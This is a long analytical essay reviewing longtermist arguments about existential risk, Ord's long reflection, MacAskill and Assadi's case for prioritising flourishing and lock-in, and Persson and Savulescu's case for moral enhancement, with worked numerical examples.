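The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a 2% risk. Even removing this century's risk entirely gains just one century, because the next century is as dangerous as this one was. Cutting the risk by a trillionth of its size gains a trillionth of a century's value, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

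The result implies that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth less the higher the risk is thought to be. Cutting it from 2% to 1% is worth half a century of human life, but cutting it from 20% to 19% is worth only five years. On Bostrom's assumptions, a one-point cut justified ten million years of delay.

Thorstad tries several ways of restoring the larger figure. One is to assume that later centuries will be better than this one. If value grows with the cube of time, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth about 60 centuries at their present value, while cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth about 75 million. Growth therefore raises the value of reducing risk far more for those who think the risk is low. Thorstad doubts that cubic growth is likely, partly because demographers expect the human population to shrink. He also considers cutting the risk in every future century at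 once. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

Thorstad finds an exception in the time of perils. If the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. (Thorstad's text gives 160, but his formula gives that figure only if the later risk is 0.01%.) If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same reduction is worth less than half a century, because humanity probably won't reach the safe period anyway. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. She should do all she can to survive if the danger lasts only for the weekend, but if it lasts all year, she has almost no chance of surviving and might do better to enjoy the days she has.

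### How much the order depends on later risk

An invented example can show what the two kinds of future imply about whether safety or flourishing should come first. Only the starting risk, one in six per century, is Ord's. Humanity can spend this century on safety, which halves the century's risk to 1/12, or on flourishing, which makes every later century worth *m* times as much as this one. If it chooses safety, it works on flourishing in the next century, so the increase in value begins a century later. This century is worth *v* either way, and later centuries count only if humanity is alive when they begin.

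Suppose first that the risk goes back to 1/6 after this century and stays there. If humanity reaches a given century, it can then expect to last six centuries, counting that one.

- Flourishing first is worth *v* + (5/6)(6*mv*) = *v* + 5*mv*.
- Safety first is worth *v* + (11/12)(*v* + 5*mv*).

Putting safety first is better only if *m*, the number of times as good enhancement would make life, is below 2.2. Humanity should therefore wait a century for enhancement that would make life twice as good, but take the risk if it would make life three times as good.

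If the risk vanishes after this century and ten thousand more centuries follow, those later centuries are worth (5/6)(10,000*mv*), or about 8,333*mv*, under flourishing first and (11/12)(*v* + 9,999*mv*), or about 9,166*mv*, under safety first. Safety first is worth more however large *m* is.

This can happen even if some later risk remains. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival from 10/12 to 11/12, which increases the expected value of everything afterwards by 10%. Waiting a century loses a share of the better future equal to the later risk per century, so a 5% risk means a 5% loss. The gain and the loss are equal when the later risk is 1/11, or about 9%. Below that, safety first is better for any *m*. Thorstad's model therefore weakens the claim that safety work has astronomical value more than the claim that it should come first.

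The example's assumption that one century's work could halve the risk is generous. If the work removed only a tenth of it, the later risk would have to be below about 2% for putting safety first to be better whatever *m* is. Some safety work could even increase the danger. Technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it, and Thorstad notes that Ord advises against developing it for this reason.

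### Whether the time of perils will end

Ord argues that a risk of one in six per century can't last more than a handful of centuries, because humanity will either reduce it or fall victim to it. This is a good reason to think the dangerous period will be short, but it doesn't make a safe ending any more likely. Thorstad points out that pessimists blame today's high risk on powerful new technology, and that future technology will be more powerful still. Pessimists therefore need a reason to expect the risk to go down.

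Ord's reason is that humanity may become wiser. He compares humanity to an adolescent who is strong enough to get into serious trouble and too impatient to think about the rest of his life. He hopes it will acquire "civilizational virtues" such as prudence, patience and unity as it matures. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail and tries to estimate what particular virtues could achieve. If the government of a country with 5% of the world's people cared about all humanity instead of only its own citizens, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk. The increase would be smaller for China and India, which each have more than 15% of the world's people. He thinks even a twentyfold increase is far less than pessimists need.

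Thorstad's estimate may be too low, because unity could also end arms races, in which each country takes risks only because the others do. His standard is also higher than is needed to justify putting safety first. If the risk did fall twentyfold from one in six, it would be below 1% a century, which is low enough to make safety first the better choice in the example above. But Thorstad's figure measures the strength of a government's motive, and even a strong motive may not reduce the risk that much.

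Patience is harder to predict. Some governments have tried giving future generations a formal voice, and Ord suggested to Fitch that legislatures could reserve seats for representatives of those generations. Thorstad expects voters to reject any government much more patient than they are. When Koehler objected that climate change and factory farming were getting worse although more people cared about them, Ord replied that moral concern can still spread within a generation. He said that nearly every English-speaking country had an environment minister within ten years of the start of the environmental movement. But having a minister doesn't solve the problem, and Ord conceded that whether moral concerns would prevail was a second challenge.

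Others hope that humanity will be safer once it has settled other planets, because a single disaster could no longer kill everyone. Thorstad agrees that this would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at about one in ten thousand per century, a tiny part of his estimate of total existential risk. A pathogen could travel to Mars on the same ships as the colonists. People living around distant stars would have years of warning, but building settlements there would take many millennia. Settling the stars is also one of the choices the long reflection is meant to postpone, so anyone who relies on settlement to end the time of perils can't follow the order of Ord's plan.

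Thorstad also doubts Aschenbrenner's argument that rich societies will eventually spend enough on safety to reduce the risk. He leaves aside the possibility that an artificial intelligence might take control of civilisation and manage the risks itself. He concludes that nobody has yet given good grounds for believing the time of perils hypothesis.

Pessimists may not need to show that a safe period is likely. Wiblin imagined three equally likely futures, in which the risk rises, stays level or falls. Ord suggested a risk per century of 50% in one future, 2% in another and one in a million in the third. Humanity would last about fifty centuries on average at 2%, and about a million centuries at one in a million. The safest future therefore contributes nearly all the expected value, even though it has only a one-in-three chance.

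*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies to Thorstad in a similar way. It cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low chance of surviving a billion years. It also cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who suggests that a standard estimate of 0.1% extinction risk a year is at least ten times too high. That would put the risk at about 1% a century or less, well under the 9% threshold.

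This reply is strong against someone who only doubts that the risk will fall. In the example above, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the risk vanishes after this century, with a constant one in six otherwise, is enough to favor safety first for any *m*. Thorstad would have to be almost certain that no safe period will come, and his arguments don't support that much confidence. But the reply depends on the safety work succeeding. It also gives most of the weight to an outcome that may be improbable, so people who reject that way of handling small probabilities will resist it.

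### A pause that might never end

Even if humanity reaches security, it may not be able to pause for reflection without creating a new danger. Robin Hanson (2021) argues in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* that large changes usually happen when many people make small, similar choices, which within a few decades add up to something extremely hard to reverse. If a billion couples each select an embryo for intelligence, for example, they change the population for good, even though nobody took a bold step and humanity could easily have gone back after the first couple.

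Hanson argues that a world government would have to intervene far more to prevent such change for centuries than to prevent nuclear war or a pandemic. People would grow up in a static society and come to think it right. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could stop it from ending, perhaps forever.

Ord tried to avoid this. He warns that a single world government could become totalitarian or make bad values permanent, and he guesses that security needs only the bare minimum of binding international rules. He also says that life and progress in most areas would continue, much as they did during the Renaissance. MichaelA adds that the reflection would stop only actions that might be major and irreversible mistakes. These replies work well for a single large project, such as launching a fleet of starships. They work less well for choices about embryos, where any harm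 would come from many choices added together and no single one looks like a major mistake. Under Ord's plan, humanity would have to either let such changes happen or police a great many private decisions.

The danger of the pause depends heavily on its length. Suppose it had a one-in-100,000 chance of becoming permanent each year. The total risk would be about 0.5% over five hundred years and nearly 10% over ten thousand, and over a million years the pause would almost certainly become permanent. On these figures, Ord's pause of centuries might be an acceptable risk, but MacAskill's pause of a million years would defeat the purpose of reflecting.

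*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* attributes the dispute to differing values, since Hanson doesn't particularly want the future to go well by present human standards. That may explain his tone, but someone who cares deeply about present values has just as much reason to fear a pause that never ends. Participants might also get worse at reflecting. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could weaken humanity's rationality and capacity for moral progress.

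### Holding everyone back

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, the essayist Felix Stocker doubts that the pause could survive competition. If the first group to explore the galaxy would gain an enormous prize, each group has a reason to leave early, and a stronger one if it expects others to do the same. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could stop them. He also asks why people would accept the pause. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and most of those people would give something up for descendants further from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids.

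MichaelA replies that a humanity that had reached existential security would probably have found ways to stop individuals from endangering everyone, and could use them again. But people may accept inspections that prevent an engineered plague and still resent an official who closes a fertility clinic. Ord suggests a milder approach for some choices, such as delaying them or requiring a large supermajority. Every country would still have to enforce such a rule, and Ord's own worry that some countries run ahead when others hold back would apply here too.

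Stocker's most serious objection is that the phases can't happen in Ord's order. To remove the risk of nuclear war, humanity might need a global government, or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Either would be very hard to undo, and whether to have one is the kind of question the reflection is supposed to settle. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry, concludes that people constantly have to trade safety against keeping their options open, so it may make no sense to treat the two as separate stages.

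Ord admits that some ethical questions may be too urgent to leave until humanity is safe, a concern MacAskill and Assadi also raise about lock-in. He would have people explore these questions during the first phase. He also argues that fixing a few rules against catastrophe keeps far more options open than it closes. That is plausible for a ban on engineered plagues, but much less so for a world government, which could later close many other options.

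### Who would do the reflecting

MacAskill imagines participants in the reflection who are far more intelligent than anyone now alive, and perhaps "intellectually augmented". He thinks a higher IQ or greater empathy would, all else equal, be good on any moral view. Stocker replies that whether to augment humans is one of the main questions the participants would be meeting to answer. The same problem arises with longer lives. People who lived for ten thousand years could see the reflection through and benefit from the result, but they would first have to decide in favour of radical life extension.

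The philosopher Russell Blackford gives a reason to take this circularity seriously. He argues in *Destiny and Desire* that radical enhancement would change the standards by which people later judge whether to enhance. If enhanced people approved of what they had become, they might understand something the rest of us can't, or the enhancement might simply have made them approve. Unenhanced people aren't neutral judges either, since they may be unable to appreciate some of the goods of enhancement. Persson and Savulescu go further and argue that people need moral enhancement just to survive.

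Temporary enhancement might avoid part of the problem. If a drug made people think more clearly for a month, they could report their conclusions while taking it and check them again after it wore off. Conclusions that held up would deserve more trust, although some insights might be impossible to follow without the drug. MacAskill also suggests leaving people unenhanced and having AIs produce moral arguments, while humans make the final judgements, at least at first.

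More intelligence and more time may not produce agreement. Stocker, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, thinks some good ways of life exclude one another, as those of Athens and Sparta did, so there may be no best society to discover. In that case, MacAskill would accept a compromise in which one part of civilisation pursued art and ordinary human flourishing while others pursued pure bliss. Ord would also settle for the best compromise people could reach. Reaching a compromise is a more modest aim than discovering the truth about value, and it might take much less than ten thousand years.

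Surviving doesn't guarantee that anyone will reflect. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, thinks most of the expected future suffering would come from worlds where events slip out of control before careful and compassionate people can decide anything. Keeping humanity alive does little about those worlds. For someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering, this weakens the case for putting survival first, because the wise descendants who would put things right are least likely to be in charge in the worlds where most of the suffering would occur.

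Koehler raised a more ordinary version of the worry with Ord, that the long reflection would end up looking like politics. Ord agreed that present political debate falls far below the standard he has in mind. But he observed that philosophers and other writers can discuss the ideal future fairly calmly today because nobody can yet bring it about, and that people may fight over it fiercely once they can. If he is right, some of the reflection is best done before humanity is safe and powerful enough to act on it, so the second phase of his plan should begin during the first.

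## MacAskill and Assadi: some choices about flourishing cannot wait

Under Ord's plan, people can start thinking about the ideal future early but would postpone the largest decisions until humanity is safe. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that all of those decisions can be postponed, because they think a lasting lock-in of power and values is reasonably likely this century.

### Beckstead's trajectory changes

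The argument began as a correction to Bostrom's 2003 paper, which held that raising humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, agreed that effects on the distant future matter most, but objected that this doesn't make existential risk the only priority. Bostrom had compared reducing risk with speeding up development, but people can also change the direction development takes, which Beckstead called a trajectory change.

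If Thomas Edison had never made a light bulb, somebody else would have made one a little later, so Edison only sped things up. The US Constitution's framers, by contrast, could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote still shapes policy and is hard to amend. Preventing extinction is an extreme example of such a trajectory change, but smaller ones could also matter enormously. Beckstead later added that astronomical waste might consist of worse lives rather than fewer lives.

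Bostrom replied that becoming stuck in a radically poor state already counts as an existential catastrophe. He conceded that the concept is less useful if futures range continuously from bad to good, but suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best course over time. He also warned that anyone can make a principle safer by weakening it until it only advises doing what is best. That warning partly applies to Beckstead, who admitted that nobody can predict most trajectory changes and so leaned towards broad measures such as better education and politics. MacAskill and his colleagues try to be more specific.

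### Survival multiplied by flourishing

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats the expected value of the future as roughly the product of two factors, Surviving (*S*) and Flourishing (*F*). *S* is the probability that humanity gets through this century without a near-total loss of value. *F* is how good we should expect the future to be if humanity does get through, as a fraction of the best future it could feasibly achieve.

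Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Trammell, derives this formula from a longer one that also includes the chance of surviving later centuries. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody can affect that chance now, so it scales every option equally and can be left out of the comparison. They also assume that *F* is positive, since otherwise it would be better for humanity not to survive. The "best feasible" future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go.

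Suppose *S* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.1, which is close to MacAskill's own view. The expected value is then 0.08, or 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all risk raises it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Doubling *F* to 0.2 raises it to 16%, a gain of eight points, or four times as much. MacAskill compares removing all risk with making the future perfect, which would raise the expected value to 80%. That gain of 72 points is 36 times the gain from removing all risk. He adds that raising *F* from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk, which is consistent with the formula, since 0.8 × 0.125 is 0.1.

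The table repeats the calculation for the other values that MacAskill and Trammell consider, and the last row shows an extreme pessimist. Gains are in percentage points of the best feasible future.

| *S* | *F* | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from doubling *F* | Gain from raising *F* to 1 | Last gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 17.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 2 | 8 | 72 | 36 |
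| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 4.75 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 98.01 | 9,801 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

The ratio in the last column is above one whenever *S* is larger than *F*. MacAskill warns in his launch post, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe very likely. But someone who puts *F* at 10% would need to put the risk this century above 90% before survival became the larger problem. One commenter argued that people who study AI alignment closely almost never put the risk below 10%, but with *F* at 10%, flourishing would still be the larger problem at a risk of 50%.

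Pessimism matters more if the alternative is to double *F*, not perfect it. Doubling *F* is better than removing all risk only when *S* is above one half, whatever *F* is. The larger ratios therefore depend on how much of the gap in *F* people could close. MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal proportional progress, such as closing 1% of each gap. This also gives a ratio of 36 in the main example, but it leaves open whether 1% of one gap is as easy to close as 1% of the other.

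### Why a near-best future may be hard to reach

The case depends on *F* being low, which may seem odd to anyone who expects a future without poverty or disease. MacAskill uses the example of Cockaigne, a land in medieval dreams with endless food and sex where everyone stayed young. Medieval peasants might think that people in rich countries already live in such a land, yet those countries are far from perfect. A future that looks like utopia to us could fall just as far short of what is possible.

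In one essay in MacAskill's collected series *Better Futures* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse define a near-best future as one with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one. They compare reaching it to sailing to an uninhabited island, which is easier if the island is large and close, if the crew can navigate, or if they can send out small boats so that not everyone has to arrive. Similarly, humanity might reach a near-best future because many kinds of society are near-best, because most people come to recognise and pursue what is good, or because a few people do and bargain with the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse think none of these is likely enough to rely on.

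The island is small if the future's value is the product of several factors, because a bad result on one then spoils good results on the others. Suppose there are five factors, including how people treat animals and digital minds and what they do with the resources of space. If each goes 60% as well as it could, the future achieves only about 8% of its potential. If value were the average of the five instead, the future would achieve 60%. The low estimate of *F* therefore depends heavily on how the factors combine, which nobody knows.

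One commenter on the launch post thought a near-best future would be fairly easy to reach, because the people living in it should judge its value, and their ancestors would have steered towards it. But people can come to approve of almost anything they grow up with, and the animals or digital minds that a society mistreats may have no say in that judgment. The commenter's objection is stronger if, as the commenter believes, there are no moral truths for a contented civilisation to miss. MacAskill replies to such doubts that an antirealist, who denies objective moral facts, can still worry that the future will violate the values she would hold after careful reflection.

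### Neglected, but perhaps less tractable

MacAskill also compares how neglected the two problems are and how much difference more work on each would make. He expects flourishing to stay more neglected than survival because people badly want to stay alive. The US government values preventing one statistical death at about $10 million. Forethought calculates that, at that rate, Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. Few would pay anything to stop people thousands of years from now from making a subtle moral mistake.

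A commenter on MacAskill's post replied that people spend more on local sports teams than on anti-ageing research, although ageing kills nearly everyone who doesn't die of something else first. MacAskill answered that people care far more about not dying in the next ten years. Another commenter pointed out that a company may build dangerous AI because it expects its rivals to build it anyway, so a strong wish to live needn't produce much safety. MacAskill agreed that this was plausible. This objection weakens his forecast that a lot of money will go to survival as the dangers become obvious, but it doesn't suggest that a lot will go to flourishing.

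He thinks the case is weakest on tractability. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for research on sterilising air without anyone's permission. But fair rules for outer space or for the rights of AIs would probably need international agreement, and people may resist rules that go against their interests. The work may also come too early to be relevant, or produce results too late. Research on AI safety took years to become a field, and MacAskill and Trammell say that work on flourishing looks better if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, is at least three years away.

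AI safety is also their best reason for hope. A decade ago the field offered almost nowhere to work or donate, and it now has dozens of organisations. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether anyone is safer as a result. The question is fair because a field can grow while the danger it studies grows faster. MacAskill and Trammell suggest starting with small versions of later problems. For example, governments will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids, and their decision could set a precedent for dividing up much more distant resources.

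MacAskill and Trammell estimate that non-flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as non-survival. They guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these two factors roughly cancel. Taken literally, these figures make work on flourishing about 100 times as valuable as work on survival, yet they claim only that it is at least comparable in value. Their caution seems right, because if people can't tell whether a policy on AI rights will help or harm the far future, the policy's expected value could be close to zero, however large the problem is.

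### Which worlds get saved

MacAskill and Trammell also argue that saving the world may be worth less than it seems, because a world that needs saving is probably in a bad state. They imagine that humanity is equally likely to be in a well-run world, with *F* at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or a badly run one, with *F* at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, *F* is 10% and the risk is 20%. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one. The expected value of *F* in the worlds people save is therefore 1.9%, so saving them is worth about a fifth as much as it would be if *F* were 10%.

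MacAskill's discount for saved worlds depends on danger and poor prospects having the same causes. A commenter on the launch post suggested that competition might be an exception, since it drives the risk from AI but has also produced much of humanity's progress. A world under a single ruler might be safer but worse, and the worlds people save could then be better than average. MacAskill called the history a murky guide, because the gains from science and trade that made free societies succeed may no longer set them apart after AGI. He said he felt torn about whether centralised power would be better, so the discount deserves less confidence than the neat example suggests.

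### Whether futures are all or nothing

The case for maxipok rests largely on the assumption that futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, with almost nothing in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and examine three arguments for it.

One argument develops Bostrom's suggestion to Beckstead. Perhaps a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of possible value will eventually reach 90%, just as a planet's gravity pulls in any object that comes close enough. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of changing his mind. Radical life extension could make such a ruler possible.

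A subtler version of the argument is that people soon have enough for themselves, so in a very rich future even those who care only slightly about morality might spend nearly everything on it. But some personal desires have no natural limit, such as the desire to collect star systems. People can also spend without limit on a mistaken ideal, such as building temples to their god.

A second defence of Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a future in which a hundred billion people live happily at any given time, free from war and needless suffering. They find it intuitive that no better future, however good, would justify giving this one up for a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of the better future. But this supports Dichotomy only if the limit is low enough for most futures to approach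 it and high enough that humanity isn't close to it already.

Badness seems to have no similar limit, since ten times as many beings in agony seems roughly ten times as bad. Bad futures would then vary widely in how bad they are. MacAskill and Assadi add that, with about 10^22 star systems within reach, even a minuscule chance of the worst future could make survival bad in expectation. This step multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous value, so anyone who rejects fanaticism can reject it too.

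The remaining defence is that the best use of resources is vastly better than almost any other likely use, so a civilisation that doesn't find it, or doesn't care about it, has an almost worthless future by comparison. In one survey, over half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure behaves similarly. MacAskill and Assadi also ask whether ten years as good as the best moments of your life would be worse than three days of the best possible experience followed by years of neutral existence. Most people would probably keep the ten years, which suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is over a thousand times better than those moments. Human imagination may be a poor guide here, and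 MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

Even if the best use of resources is vastly better than the others, different groups may control different parts of space. Suppose one group uses its resources in the best way and everyone else produces almost nothing of value. If that group controls 30% of the resources, the future achieves about 30% of its potential, and raising the group's share to 31% adds a percentage point. Maxipok gives no reason to seek that gain, because it doesn't come from preventing an existential catastrophe. The example works best with a few large groups, because with thousands of independent ones, good and bad choices would tend to average out and it would be harder for anyone to shift the total.

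MacAskill and Assadi's other general objection is that nobody knows which of these pictures is right. Someone who gives some credence to all-or-nothing futures and some to a smooth range should put plenty of probability on outcomes in the middle. A defender of Dichotomy might answer that the all-or-nothing view deserves more weight because it makes the best futures so much better. But by that reasoning, a view on which the best use is 100,000 times better than ordinary uses would outweigh one on which it is 1,000 times better, and a still more extreme view would outweigh both.

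This is a strong case against treating maxipok as a strict rule. But Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, and a rule of thumb can be useful even if it sometimes fails. Rival governments that would never agree on an ideal society might still agree not to destroy the world. To replace maxipok in practice, MacAskill and Assadi need to show both that better options exist and that people can find them by looking beyond survival.

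### A government that saves the world and makes it worse

MacAskill and Assadi give an example in which maxipok leads to the wrong choice. In it, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with engineered weapons, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If *V* is the value of a surviving future without the government, the expected value is 0.99*V* without the government and 0.95*V* with it. Forming the government therefore loses 4% of *V*, but someone following maxipok would support it.

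MacAskill and Assadi separate the two effects with a formula. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. With *b* for the status quo and *x* for the new policy, the total change is

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

The first term is the gain from greater safety, here 0.01*V*. The second is the effect on the quality of the future, here −0.05*V*. Together they give −0.04*V*.

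The answer depends on how large the risk is and how long it lasts. If the risk were above 5%, the world government would be the better choice, and at Ord's one in six it would be much better. It would also be better if a smaller risk persisted. A government that removed a 1% risk in each of six successive centuries would raise the chance of survival over that period from about 94% to 100%, which outweighs a 5% loss of value.

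The loss also has to be permanent. If people could restore their freedoms after a thousand years of a billion-year future, the damage would be negligible on this scale. If the harm had only a 20% chance of lasting forever, the expected loss would be 1%, and the two options would be about equal. Disagreement about the example is therefore largely about how likely the harm is to be permanent.

### Whether later generations can improve the rest

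Defenders of the survival-first ordering often say that later generations can fix whatever is wrong with a surviving world. A stronger claim is that every effect short of extinction eventually fades, as past empires and cultural revolutions have. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this wouldn't vindicate maxipok. It would favour preventing only the end of the civilisation that humans began. An AI that killed everyone might continue that civilisation, in which case preventing such a takeover would matter much less.

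They also think that AGI and space settlement could make lasting effects much more likely. A human government changes as its leaders die and their successors disagree, but an AI enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and compare itself with the original to check that its goals hadn't drifted. In space, the distances between stars may make a settled system easy to defend even against a much stronger attacker, so whoever claims territory first might keep it indefinitely.

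A short period of power could be enough to cause lock-in. A dictator who secured ten years might use them to gain twenty more, and if AGI arrived in that time, he might be able to stay in power indefinitely. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. It may not be complete, though, because an AI that never changed its goals would still learn about the world, and what it learned could change how it applied those goals.

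A reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that if existential risk is especially high in the coming years, people should concentrate on it until it falls, at least where they have to choose. MacAskill agreed with the basic point, provided that the less urgent work would get more attention later, but he thought people generally overstate the case for waiting. His *Supplement* with Trammell accepts that future AI labour could make much early work redundant, but adds that some opportunities close early and that the value of early work may be very high even after a 90% discount.

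An invented example shows how much lock-in it would take to reverse the order. *S* is again 0.8 and *F* is 0.1. Humanity can use its effort now to raise either *S* to 0.81 or *F* to 0.105. The safety work is useful only now, but later generations can do the work on flourishing equally well unless lock-in comes first.

- Flourishing first is worth 0.8 × 0.105 = 0.084.
- Safety first is worth 0.81 × 0.105 = 0.08505 if there is no lock-in, and 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081 if there is.

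Safety first is better if the chance of lock-in is below about 26%. With no chance of lock-in, it is better even though work on flourishing does four times as much good, because humanity can have both safety and flourishing. MacAskill's ratios alone therefore aren't enough to settle which should come first. The claim that lock-in is at least as likely as extinction isn't enough either, because he cites forecasts of only about 1% and 4% for extinction this century. The case for flourishing first requires a considerably higher chance of lock-in, or work on flourishing that is much more effective now than later.

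Several commenters on MacAskill's post defended prioritizing survival on other grounds. One said that getting through this century isn't enough, because humanity needs existential security, which is much harder to achieve. MacAskill replied that later risks reduce the value of work on survival and work on flourishing equally, and that the most likely ways to lower those risks, such as making human decisions wiser, look more like work on flourishing. His reply holds within his model, but it means that some of the disagreement is about what to call the work, since Ord would count the same work as part of reaching existential security.

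Another commenter said that preventing extinction often seems the most reliable way to produce a good future. Giving digital beings rights, for example, could protect them from terrible treatment, but it could also take control away from humanity if these beings came to vastly outnumber humans. Others answered that survival might be bad, since most wild animals may live bad lives and people might create digital minds that suffer. MacAskill thought wild animals would be a tiny part of the future population but agreed with the general concern. In *Discussion Thread* (2025), a forum debate on the same choice, one participant called the value of a surviving future positive "but not robustly" so.

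Uncertainty about how to act affects work on survival as well. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok* objected that nobody knows whether to reduce the danger from AI by stopping its development or by building a safe version first. The aims of survival and flourishing also overlap. A nuclear war that left survivors could destroy many leading democracies, so preventing one protects flourishing even if the war would have been unlikely to cause extinction. MacAskill accepted this too.

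Much of what MacAskill and Assadi propose is a form of delay. They suggest a temporary ban on claiming territory in space, clauses that make major treaties expire unless governments renew them, and slower development of AGI to give people time to deliberate. These measures have to be adopted early because their purpose is to let people postpone other choices. None of them requires anyone to hurry towards longer human lives or greater human intelligence. A person could accept the whole argument and still postpone radical enhancement, provided that nobody used the delay to impose a permanent settlement on their own terms.

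### Viatopia

MacAskill calls a society that has kept its choices open "viatopia". Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as an intermediate state on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill thinks people can recognise a society that is well placed to find a good future without knowing what that future looks like. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around without knowing where they should end up. Ord's long reflection is one proposal for what viatopia might be.

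MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which describes an ideal society and aims straight for it. Past utopias often look horrible to later generations, and ours might too. In a 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he warns that locking in today's best guesses would lock in mistakes nobody can yet see. He thinks the other alternative, solving the most urgent problems one at a time, gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, for instance on whether to speed up AI to cure disease or slow it down to become wiser.

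His provisional list of what viatopia needs begins with goods that would help a society whatever its goals, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. Viatopia also needs people who are able and willing to reflect on their values, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. Survival is therefore one of several conditions to work on together, whereas Ord makes it the first phase. Setting priorities among these conditions is still hard, since building abundance quickly could raise the risk of catastrophe.

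One Forethought reader doubted there would be enough public will to slow down and ask what should come after superintelligence. Another proposed keeping every answer provisional forever. That would protect against mistakes, but it might also prevent humanity from committing to something very good. MacAskill wants viatopia's institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Some lock-in may therefore be unavoidable, and the institutions' designers would have to decide early which rules to make permanent.

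## Persson and Savulescu: moral enhancement before cognitive enhancement

Ord's plan and most of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals would let radical enhancement wait. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu doubt that all of it can wait, because they fear that people as they are now won't survive their own technology. They made this argument in a 2008 paper, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, and developed it in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012).

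Cognitive enhancement improves abilities such as memory, attention and learning, for instance with drugs that doctors now prescribe for Alzheimer's disease or attention disorders. Persson and Savulescu use "moral enhancement" mainly to mean strengthening people's altruism and sense of justice. Parents and teachers have always tried to do this, but Persson and Savulescu propose adding drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods.

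### Why smarter people might be more dangerous

John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the five claims that make up the 2008 argument. In outline, they are:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, increasingly lets small groups or single people harm millions.
3. In a population as large as Earth's, a few people will want to do this unless humanity is extensively morally enhanced.
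4. Moral enhancement on that scale isn't possible now and won't be soon.
5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement makes it more so, until people find and apply effective moral enhancement.

Suppose that in any given year one person in ten million would destroy humanity if they had the means. If 10,000 people have the means, the risk is about 0.1% a year, and if a million have them, it is nearly 10%. A treatment that made nine in ten of the would-be destroyers harmless would cut that 10% to about 1%, but the risk would return to nearly 10% once ten million people had the means. To keep the risk down, moral improvement therefore has to keep pace with access to weapons.

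Harris disputes the first claim. Persson and Savulescu (2008) illustrate it with a gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech within minutes, and say it is almost never possible to save that many lives so quickly. Harris answers with a passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people, and with the vaccination campaign that ended smallpox. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) reply that people can make such rescues only in an emergency, whereas most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day. The smallpox campaign took ten years and had to reach every country, while someone releasing the virus at major airports could start a global epidemic much faster.

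They also argue that a killer takes away a person's whole future, while a rescuer preserves only one of the countless conditions for it and so can't claim credit for all of it. This is less convincing, because by their own definition, to benefit someone is to make her better off than she would otherwise have been. If a lifeguard pulls out a drowning swimmer who then lives another forty years, the lifeguard has given her the same forty years that a murderer would have taken.

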